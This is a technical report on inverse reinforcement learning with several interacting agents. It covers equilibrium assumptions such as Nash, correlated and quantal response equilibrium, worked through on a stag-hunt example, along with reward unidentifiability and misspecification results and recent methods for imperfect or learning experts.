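# Learning reward functions from observed experts to improve how AI systems interact with others

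## What it means to learn a reward from experts who interact

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens, and it represents the agent's goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Researchers posed the IRL problem in the late 1990s for a single agent. The multi-agent version, where several agents act at once and each one's best move depends on what the others do, followed about ten years later, and much of its theory dates from 2024 or after.

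Suppose two people cook dinner together every evening in a small kitchen while a robot records them. One mostly chops and washes, the other mostly minds the stove, and they pass each other without colliding. One evening the first cook is away, and the robot has to work beside the second. It has little besides the recordings to learn from, and nobody has told it how much a spilled pan matters compared with ten minutes' delay, or who gives way at the sink. *Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi) presents a method for jobs of this kind, in which a learner studies expert demonstrations and then joins a human on the same task.

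A few terms describe the kitchen precisely enough for an algorithm. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where each person stands, what is on the stove, which knives are clean. In each time step every agent takes an *action*, and the actions together form the joint action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and each cook has one. The *reward function* gives each agent a number for each state and joint action. An agent looks beyond the next number and tries to maximise its *discounted return*,

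r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

An *expert* is any agent, human or machine, whose behaviour the system learns from. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions that all the agents took in them. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019), the demonstrations are the system's only guidance, and it cannot ask the experts for more.

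### Copying the expert or inferring the reward

The simplest option for the robot is to copy the absent cook. *Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the action the cook took in each state. It doesn't use a reward, and the robot doesn't need to practise in the kitchen. But the copy is only reliable in situations like those in the recordings. A small error puts the robot in a state the cook never reached, where its prediction is little better than a guess, and this leads to more errors. If someone moves the stove to the opposite wall, much of what the robot copied becomes useless.

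IRL first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. It then usually trains a policy on the recovered reward, as *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes. When the stove moves, the robot keeps the reward and computes a new policy. The argument for inferring a reward first is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* traces to the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and that Abbeel and Ng (2004) repeat in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng use the example of motorway driving. Replaying a good driver's exact path would fail because the traffic is different each time, but a preference for keeping one's distance and staying on the road applies in any traffic.

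Abbeel and Ng rightly call this idea a presupposition of reinforcement learning. It is plausible for the cook's actual reward. It is less obviously true of a reward that an algorithm chose because it fitted some recordings, and even less so when half of what happens in the kitchen depends on another person. The rest of this report examines whether an inferred reward does carry over to new surroundings and new partners.

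### Fitting a reward to a single expert

Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Two apply when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the third applies to the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. They also found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem the field has worked on since. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward that fits the observed policy and makes it beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find this reward.

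Abbeel and Ng found a way to make some of that difficulty harmless. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the right-hand lane". The return of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the policy's discounted feature totals, so a learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. To approach that match, their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops once no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a bounded number of rounds.

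They also acknowledged that the procedure may not find the expert's true reward. The guarantee applies only to the policy, and only in the environment where the matching took place, because feature totals depend on how that environment responds to actions. It does not extend to using the learned weights in other environments.

Their first experiment nonetheless shows why a compact reward is attractive. The world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the reward depended only on which of 64 square blocks the agent was in, so the learner could use 64 weights instead of a policy specifying an action for each of 16,384 cells. With a handful of expert trajectories, the IRL learner came close to the expert's performance. A learner that repeated the expert's action in cells it had seen the expert visit, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the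 copying rule could not generalise from one cell to its neighbour, while the IRL learner had the right features and an exact model of how the grid worked. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that IRL generally assumes either known dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next) or a chance to practise in the environment, and says that this set-up can require less expert data than offline imitation "in some but not all situations".

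In a second experiment, one of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced the character of all five. The learned weights mostly make sense. The reward learned from considerate driving gave collisions a weight of −0.077, and the reward learned from trying to hit as many cars as possible gave them +0.234. In the fifth style, the author kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight there too, 0.009. That weight worked well enough to reproduce the driving, but it describes the motive poorly, because the driver was indifferent to crashes and did not seek them.

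Matching feature totals also leaves a choice open, because many policies and mixtures of policies reach the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those counts. Where actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

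P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where ζ is a trajectory, R(ζ) is the total reward along it, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal totals are equally likely, and a trajectory whose total is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula thus allows the expert to make mistakes, so long as expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For random dynamics Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the expression by the probabilities of the transitions along the way, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, does without that assumption by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL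 at the time.

The algorithm fits the reward by starting from arbitrary weights and correcting them repeatedly. For each set of weights, it calculates how often an agent that followed the formula would visit each state. It sweeps backwards from the possible end points to get the action probabilities, then forwards from the start to get the visits. Next it compares the resulting feature counts with the expert's. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles, and if they cover fewer, it lowers the weight. When the counts match, the weights make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The sweeps are the computationally demanding part, because the algorithm has to repeat them after every correction. They also require a model of the dynamics.

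Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite-positioning records covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The algorithm learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from their start and end points:

| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Routes at least 90% correct |
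|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning (an earlier IRL method) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain is modest. The more important result is that a single set of weights worked for every destination, even though each destination makes a slightly different decision problem. This is only a mild form of the transfer expected from IRL, because the city and the pool of drivers stayed the same.

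### Several agents at once

The taxi model and the simulated motorway each have only one decision-maker. Both are *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of one agent in an environment that responds to its actions according to fixed probabilities. Other cars can appear in such a model only as part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view "solipsistic" and proposed that the field adopt a broader one from game theory. Mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced that broader view in 1953, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Problems*.

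A *Markov game* has a set of states and two or more agents, each with its own set of actions. In state s, the agents simultaneously choose actions a₁, …, aₙ. The game then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). The other agents' actions therefore affect both the next state and agent i's immediate reward. With only one agent, the definition reduces to a Markov decision process.

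In a Markov decision process, some policy is always at least as good as every other from every state, so "the expert acts optimally" has a clear meaning. In a Markov game, it has a clear meaning only once the other players' policies are fixed. Littman's experiments with a toy football game, played by two agents on a four-by-five grid, illustrate this. He used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a player against an opponent that moved at random, and the player won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent. The same policy won 26.1% against an opponent with simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The quality of a policy is therefore defined only relative to an opponent. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes a Markov decision process with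 a best policy. A different opponent produces a different process, which may have a different best policy.

Littman's way out was to judge each policy by its result against the worst possible opponent. That suits games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and he noted that such games leave no room for cooperation. A cook who prepares for the most destructive partner imaginable will not get much dinner made. The more general answer is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

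Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i, every alternative policy πᵢ and every state, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted return and π₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium policies of all the others. Each agent's policy is optimal given the rest, and nobody's is optimal in isolation.

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Take two hunters who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to go after a stag or a hare. In each cell the first number is Player 1's reward and the second is Player 2's:

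| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(In the textbook stag hunt, a lone hare hunter still catches something. Here a mismatch leaves both players with nothing, to keep the numbers simple.) If both hunt the stag, a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 0, so neither switches. If both hunt the hare, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so again neither switches, although both would gain by switching together. If they choose differently, either player gains by switching alone. The game therefore has two equilibria in *pure* policies (policies without randomness): both Stag and both Hare. An observer who knows the rewards cannot tell from them alone which of the two a given pair of hunters will settle on.

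With one expert, IRL looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is optimal or nearly so. When several experts interact, Yu and colleagues write, some notion of equilibrium must replace optimality, so the algorithm looks for a set of rewards, one per agent, under which the recorded joint behaviour is an equilibrium. They add that the Nash equilibrium fits people poorly because it assumes agents never choose a worse action, so several methods instead use the quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always.

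### The first multi-agent version

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) was the first attempt to infer the rewards of several agents, and it did not use an equilibrium. It simulated four road junctions, two of them near a highway, with one agent controlling the signals at each. An agent could give the green light to any of four combinations of directions, and it saw whether the traffic waiting for each combination was low, medium or high. That makes 81 states per junction but about 43 million for the four together, too many to handle as a single problem. Natarajan and colleagues therefore inferred each agent's reward separately, with a linear program like Ng and Russell's. A central controller then set all four signals to maximise a weighted sum of the four rewards. They also used the average reward per time step instead of discounting, arguing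 that discounting can make a policy short-sighted.

The experts were short lists of hand-written rules, which gave priority to highway traffic at the two junctions near the highway. The learner agreed with the experts in more and more states as the number of training examples grew to about 8,000. Beyond that, it began to depart from their rules and improve on them. During the simulation, the number of vehicles at the signals stayed nearly constant under the learned controller but climbed steeply under the experts' rules, because each rule list favoured one direction and let the other queues build up.

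Natarajan and colleagues showed that a reward inferred from mediocre experts can be worth optimising afresh, at least on the same four junctions. They also concluded that their learner had found the correct reward function, but their evidence does not establish this. The rule lists were not based on a reward function that could be compared with the learned one, and the experiments measured traffic.

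The method leaves out the interaction itself. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Natarajan and colleagues with the first extension of IRL to several agents and note that it does not address competitive settings, which need the concepts of game theory. Because one controller sets every signal, no agent has to anticipate another, and there is no question of which equilibrium they are in. The kitchen robot does have to anticipate the person at the stove, because it controls only its own arms and the person decides independently. In 2014, Lin and colleagues worked out how to infer rewards from an observed Nash equilibrium in Markov games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

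## The assumed link between rewards and joint behaviour

Lin and colleagues could infer rewards from a recorded game because they assumed that the players were in a Nash equilibrium. Every method in the field similarly assumes a rule that determines the agents' joint behaviour from their rewards and the dynamics. Inference looks for rewards that would have produced the recorded behaviour under that rule, so two methods with different rules can infer different rewards from the same demonstrations. If the experts did not follow the assumed rule, the inferred rewards may be wrong however much data there is.

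We can work out most of the rules by hand using the example of the two hunters introduced earlier. They earn 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt the hare, and nothing if they choose differently.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

The Nash rule needs no information about the agents beyond the rewards and the dynamics, because it assumes that each agent chooses perfectly and correctly anticipates the others' policies. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tests multi-agent inference against ordinary IRL in a small football game. Lin and colleagues objected that ordinary IRL treats the other agents as passive. Football has a winner and a loser, but in games that don't, there is more than one plausible idea of what rational players do. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum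 Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) splits the two-player case into five inference problems, each with its own rule, so an observer has to decide which one applies before inferring anything.

Besides the two pure equilibria, the Nash rule allows a third outcome, in which each hunter picks Stag with probability 1/4. Both actions then earn 0.75 on average, so neither hunter gains by changing strategy.

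The Nash rule does not allow for mistakes. Suppose a recording shows two hunters who each choose Stag 95% of the time and Hare 5% of the time. With such a partner, Stag earns 2.85 on average and Hare earns 0.05, so a perfect chooser would never pick Hare. Perfect choosers randomise only between equally good actions, so an observer who insists on the Nash rule must conclude from a few slips that each hunter finds Stag and Hare equally good, even though 95% of their choices were Stag.

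Nash equilibrium also assumes that the agents randomise independently. *Correlated equilibrium* drops that assumption. It is a probability distribution σ over joint actions, and one can picture a mediator who draws a joint action from σ and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. For every agent i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative aᵢ′,

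Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. If the hunters toss a coin each morning and both go after the stag on heads and the hare on tails, they satisfy this condition. Each picks Stag half the time and they never miss each other, which no pair of independent policies could achieve. Real agents may get the same effect from a traffic light or from a habit they share. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, name a 2011 paper by Waugh and colleagues as the example of inference from correlated equilibrium.

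To infer rewards, the observer needs the frequencies of joint actions, because the agents' separate policies don't show how they coordinate. Given those frequencies, the condition is linear in the rewards, so it is easy to compute with. However, it is weak for predicting behaviour. The hunters could use a coin with any bias and still satisfy the condition, so the rewards alone don't determine how often they hunt the stag. The rule also doesn't explain where the common signal comes from, and it leaves as little room for mistakes as the Nash rule.

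### Quantal response equilibrium

The *quantal response equilibrium* still requires agents to anticipate one another correctly, but it lets them choose imperfectly. Agent i picks action a with probability

πᵢ(a) = exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(a′))

where Qᵢ(a) is the reward that agent i can expect from action a given the others' policies, and the sum runs over all of agent i's actions. In a Markov game, Qᵢ also includes discounted future rewards. The rationality parameter βᵢ is an extra input. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as βᵢ grows the choice becomes nearly perfect. Since each agent's probabilities depend on everyone else's, an equilibrium is a set of policies that satisfies all these equations at once. The logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which Yu and colleagues use in their adversarial method, is a close relative.

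If a hunter's partner picks Stag with probability q, Stag earns 3q on average and Hare earns 1 − q, so the advantage of Stag is 4q − 1. With p₁ and p₂ as the two hunters' probabilities of choosing Stag, the equations become

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁(4p₂ − 1)))

p₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂(4p₁ − 1)))

Let β₁ be 0.5 and β₂ be 1. One way to solve the equations is to guess that both probabilities are 0.5, put the guess into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results. The first round gives 0.62 and 0.73, the second gives 0.72 and 0.82, and the numbers settle at 0.78 and 0.89. If β₁ were also 1, the second hunter's probability would be 0.94. It is lower here because the first hunter is less reliable, which makes Stag less attractive.

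With β = 5 for both hunters, the answer depends on the starting guess:

| β₁, β₂ | Equilibrium probabilities of Stag |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| 1, 1 | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | both 0.008, both 0.17, or both nearly 1 |

At the low equilibrium, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.008, so Stag earns the other about 0.02 and Hare about 0.99. When the difference of −0.97 is multiplied by 5, the choice rule gives a probability of about 0.008 again. At the high equilibrium, each hunter expects 3 from Stag and almost nothing from Hare, and picks Hare about three times in ten million. The equilibrium at 0.17 is unstable, because if both hunters thought the other slightly more or less likely to choose Stag, they would drift to the high or low equilibrium respectively.

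Noise therefore makes the equilibrium unique only when there is enough of it. In this game, a small change in p₂ changes p₁ by at most β₁ times that amount, and a small change in p₁ changes p₂ by at most β₂ times that amount. If β₁β₂ is below 1, any difference between two candidate solutions shrinks on each round of the calculation, so there can be only one equilibrium. When both hunters have the same β, extra equilibria appear once β reaches about 3.6.

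This contradicts a claim by Freihaut and Ramponi. They add a bonus for randomness, with weight λ, to each agent's reward, and state that the resulting *entropy-regularised* game has a unique equilibrium. Its equilibria are quantal response equilibria with β = 1/λ, so the hunters' game with λ = 0.2 is a counterexample. The claim holds at every noise level in the games that Virk and colleagues study, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

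Under the quantal rule, mistakes happen less often the more reward they lose. The rule can therefore explain the hunters who slip 5% of the time, but not a mistake that is more common than one that loses less reward.

### Limited reasoning about others

All three equilibrium rules assume that agents have come to expect exactly what the others will do. Drivers who meet once at a motorway merge have had no chance to learn this. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, assume instead that people reason about each other to a limited depth. In their *quantal level-k* model, a level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver responds to the others as though they were all at level 0, a level-2 driver responds as though they were all at level 1, and so on. The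 responses are noisy and follow the same exponential formula as before.

Because each level builds on the one below, the model gives a single prediction for each level. If level-0 hunters choose at random and β is 1, level 1 picks Stag with probability 0.73, level 2 with 0.87 and level 3 with 0.92. At β = 5, level 1 already picks Stag 99% of the time, and the hare equilibrium never appears. But if level-0 hunters always pick Hare, level 1 picks Stag less than 1% of the time, and every deeper level does much the same. Which equilibrium the model predicts therefore depends on the assumption about level 0.

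Nobody can observe a driver's level, so Tian and colleagues infer it along with the reward. Their algorithm computes every level's policy under the current guess of the rewards. It first treats all levels as equally likely, then after each recorded action raises the probability of the levels that made that action likely. It then adjusts the rewards to make the recordings more probable, weighting each level by its probability, and repeats these steps with the new rewards.

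The training data were 30 real merges, and the test data were 15 others. One of the two comparison methods assumes everybody reasons at depth one, and the other fixes in advance which driver leads and which follows.

| Method | Average distance from the real trajectories | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Depth inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at depth one | 17.38 | 73% |
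| Leader and follower fixed in advance | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test merge, the depth-one method produced a deadlock in which both simulated drivers held back until the end of the lane forced one of them in. The two methods also inferred different rewards. With inferred depths, the merging driver's reward balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the reward of the driver with right of way put most weight on progress and comfort. With depth one for everybody, both drivers' inferred rewards put most weight on safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result more natural, since drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. However, the drivers' real rewards are unknown, and 15 merges is a small sample. The scores support the combination of reward and reasoning model, but they aren't evidence for the reward alone.

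The model also fixes each driver's level for the whole encounter. In the traffic data, Tian and colleagues noticed drivers who seemed to compete for an advantage in the first moments, and a fixed level cannot represent this behaviour.

Tian's drivers know what the other driver wants, even if they misjudge how hard the other is thinking, but new teammates may not know each other's goals. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) gives each agent a belief about its partner's goals, expressed as probabilities over a short list of predefined reward functions. (*Theory of mind* is the psychologists' term for explaining others' behaviour by their mental states.) When the partner acts, the belief shifts towards the reward functions that made the action likely. The method first reconstructs how each agent's belief would have changed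 during the recording. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL for one agent at a time, simulating the partner according to the agent's belief at that moment.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a medic and an explorer could evacuate a victim only by acting together in the same place. The experts were programs with known rewards. When the learner was given the explorer's true reward, it inferred that the medic's reward had a weight of 0.25 for evacuating victims (the true value was 0.63) and 0.27 for waiting (the true value was 0.03). The inferred reward reproduced the medic's behaviour more accurately than it matched the true weights. The medic's difference from the demonstrations, summed over counts of features such as victims treated, was 4.52. Even the true reward gave a difference of 2.38, because of chance in the simulation, and the opposite reward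 gave 30.55.

The method depends heavily on its list of ready-made rewards. A list that left out the true reward but included a task-minded and a helpful partner did about as well for the medic, with a difference of 4.50. When the learner assumed that the partner wanted the exact opposite of its real goals, the inferred weights never settled. The method cannot represent a partner whose goals are unlike any on the list. Wu and colleagues had not yet tested it with people.

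### One single-agent problem per agent

A simpler way to deal with the partner is to take its policy from the recording and hold it fixed. As in Littman's football game, agent i then faces a Markov decision process, with the dynamics

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

and any single-agent IRL method can infer agent i's reward. Repeating this for each agent turns a game of N agents into N separate problems, the approach of Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inputs are the joint dynamics and an estimate of everyone's policy. The algorithm never has to compute an equilibrium, which is often the most expensive step.

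The shortcut is valid within limits. If each agent's policy is optimal given the others' policies, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the single-agent treatment of traffic lights by Natarajan and colleagues, the shortcut includes the other agents' actions in each agent's problem.

The reduction can't predict how a partner would respond to a change. If the second hunter always goes for the stag, the first hunter chooses between payoffs of 3 and 0. The first hunter's payoffs when the second hunts hare don't affect this choice, so the method may assign them any values. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned naively this way tend to cause undesirable behaviour when other players take part.

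### When the experts do not follow the rule

An observer who assumes the wrong rule usually infers the wrong reward. Suppose the first hunter has β = 1 and wrongly believes that the partner chooses Stag only 10% of the time. The hunter then estimates the advantage of Stag as 4 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.6 and chooses it 35% of the time. The partner actually chooses Stag 90% of the time, so Stag's true advantage is 2.6. An observer who assumes a quantal response equilibrium takes the hunter's beliefs to be correct and so wrongly concludes that the hunter prefers hares even beside a reliable partner, and more recordings would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

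Systematic errors cause the same problem. A cook who burns the onions every evening may like them burnt, or may dislike them burnt and always misjudge the heat. The quantal rule allows only for occasional lapses, so it favours the first explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that inferring the expert's rationality together with the reward, instead of assuming it, can't avoid the problem without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R paired with a *planner* p, which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. All the person's biases belong to p. The observer knows the policy π exactly and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

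It is too easy to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the person's policy, π. In one such pair, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. In another, the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. In a third, the planner produces π regardless of the reward, which is zero everywhere. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Watching the person in more environments reduces some other kinds of ambiguity, but doesn't necessarily reduce this one.

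When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The three pairs above follow from π in a few short steps, so they are about as simple as any explanation of π can be. A sensible pair (p, R) also always has a twin that reverses both the planner and the reward. The twin fits just as well and is almost exactly as simple, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones because it has to record a person's many biases. They call this a conjecture. The argument from the twin doesn't depend on it, but does assume a reasonable programming language.

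They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

In practice, IRL assumes a planner, so it matters how wrong that assumption may be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the three rules commonly used with a single agent. They supposed that the expert follows one rule while the learner assumes another, and that the learner finds a reward that explains the data perfectly under its assumed rule. They then asked whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

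| Rule the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice, the single-agent relative of quantal response | Any rule in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

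The middle row is fairly encouraging, because the noise can have almost any shape as long as the best action remains the most common one. That condition fails when an expert consistently makes the same mistake, like the cook who burns the onions every evening.

A mistake about the discount factor γ or the dynamics is more serious, and none of the three rules is robust to one. Skalse and Abate cautioned that their analysis had required exactly the same policies, and they expected a small mistake to do only limited damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. With a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, no standard rule can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however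 small the mistake. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, which means almost unrelated.

A tiny mistake about the discount factor can have a large effect. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any path the added terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so an agent with discount factor γ behaves as before. An observer who assumes γ therefore can't rule out a reward that contains an enormous Φ. If the real discount factor is γ′, the terms no longer cancel, and each move earns an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), which depends on the state reached. However close γ and γ′ are, a large enough Φ makes this extra reward outweigh everything else in the reward function.

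Skalse and Abate also considered errors in the recorded policy itself, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. Under the noisy rules, even a tiny error can be compatible with a reward almost as far as possible from the true one. This is less serious than it sounds, because the extreme cases include experts who are nearly indifferent. A very slight preference and its opposite both lead to almost random behaviour, so mistaking one for the other does such an expert little harm.

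All these results concern the worst case over all possible rewards. An observer may avoid this case by restricting the candidates, for example to rewards that depend on a few features, provided the true reward is still among them. The results are for single agents, but the same difficulty arises in games when they are reduced to one problem per agent. In each of those problems, the partner's policy is part of the dynamics, so a wrong model of the partner means wrong dynamics.

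### Replacing perfect experts with other assumptions

Virk and colleagues infer rewards and rationality together in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Recordings alone are not enough for this, because the quantal formula contains only the product of β and the expected reward, so careful players with little at stake can behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues therefore assume the overall size of the reward. Their method estimates the product from the frequencies of the players' actions by least squares, a standard fitting technique, and then uses the assumed size to separate β from the reward. They proved that the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed plays, so four times the data halves the error.

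The method needs players who do not choose uniformly at random and features whose effects can be distinguished in the data. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of rationality is off, but the relative weights of the features stay right. That is enough to predict the same players in the same game, but not to weigh one agent's interests against another's, which the central traffic controller of Natarajan and colleagues did when it added four agents' rewards together.

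Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a formula for how experts choose. They ask for a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short. Let dₖ be the *occupancy measure* of demonstrator k, which gives how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The method keeps every reward r that satisfies

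max r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

where the maximum is over the occupancy measures d of all possible policies, and εₖ is the most that demonstrator k could be losing. It then keeps only the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of surviving rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the set comes close to the one a perfect expert would have given if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to perfect. This can also happen when no demonstrator is close to perfect, if their shortcomings together rule out each wrong reward. In some constructed cases, methods based on maximum entropy or on ranking the demonstrators kept a fixed error no matter how close to perfect the demonstrators were. The approach needs accurate bounds on how far each demonstrator is from perfect, because a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward and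 a loose one rules out very little. A constant reward always survives, so the method needs another criterion to choose among the remaining rewards. The theory covers single agents.

Experts may also look irrational because the recording omits information they acted on. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, then under ordinary IRL, B may appear to be the better treatment and the doctors may appear to choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Similarly, if one of the two cooks steps aside because the other calls out a warning, a silent video would omit the reason.

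Benac and colleagues measure how much missing information it would take to make the doctors look competent. Their algorithm first fits one reward to all the records. It then keeps that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments for each patient that bring the doctors' choices up to a chosen level of agreement with the optimal policy. In simulations, larger gaps in the records led to proportionally larger adjustments. The measure can't be used to identify what was missing or to distinguish missing information from bad decisions, since large enough adjustments could account for any behaviour. Benac and colleagues start by trusting the doctors, but someone who trusted the records more would interpret the same adjustments as the doctors' errors.

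The remaining case is experts who are still learning. Equilibrium rules treat their early moves as mistakes, but these can be informative. Hunters who have settled on the stag never show how much they value hunting a hare, while beginners try both. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses records of such learning to infer a payoff rule that an outside party imposes on all the agents, such as a congestion charge or a platform's bonus scheme. In its model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, the agent moves every score towards what that action would have earned against the others' latest moves, then picks high-scoring actions more often. The algorithm tries a payoff rule, calculates how the scores would have changed under it, and adjusts the rule to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

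An and Du proved that, under their model of choice, the records can determine the differences between payoffs but not their absolute level. Their method recovered those differences in simulations, including some with about a hundred participants. It replaces an equilibrium assumption with an assumption about how the agents learn, and the agents in their main experiments learned in the way the method assumes. An and Du have not shown how well the method works when agents learn differently, as people may.

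## Why different rewards explain the same joint behaviour

Even if an observer assumes the right rule and has enough recordings to know every agent's policy exactly, many different rewards would still produce those policies. The *feasible reward set* contains all of these rewards. Under the Nash rule, it consists of every combination of reward functions, one per agent, that makes the recorded policies an equilibrium.

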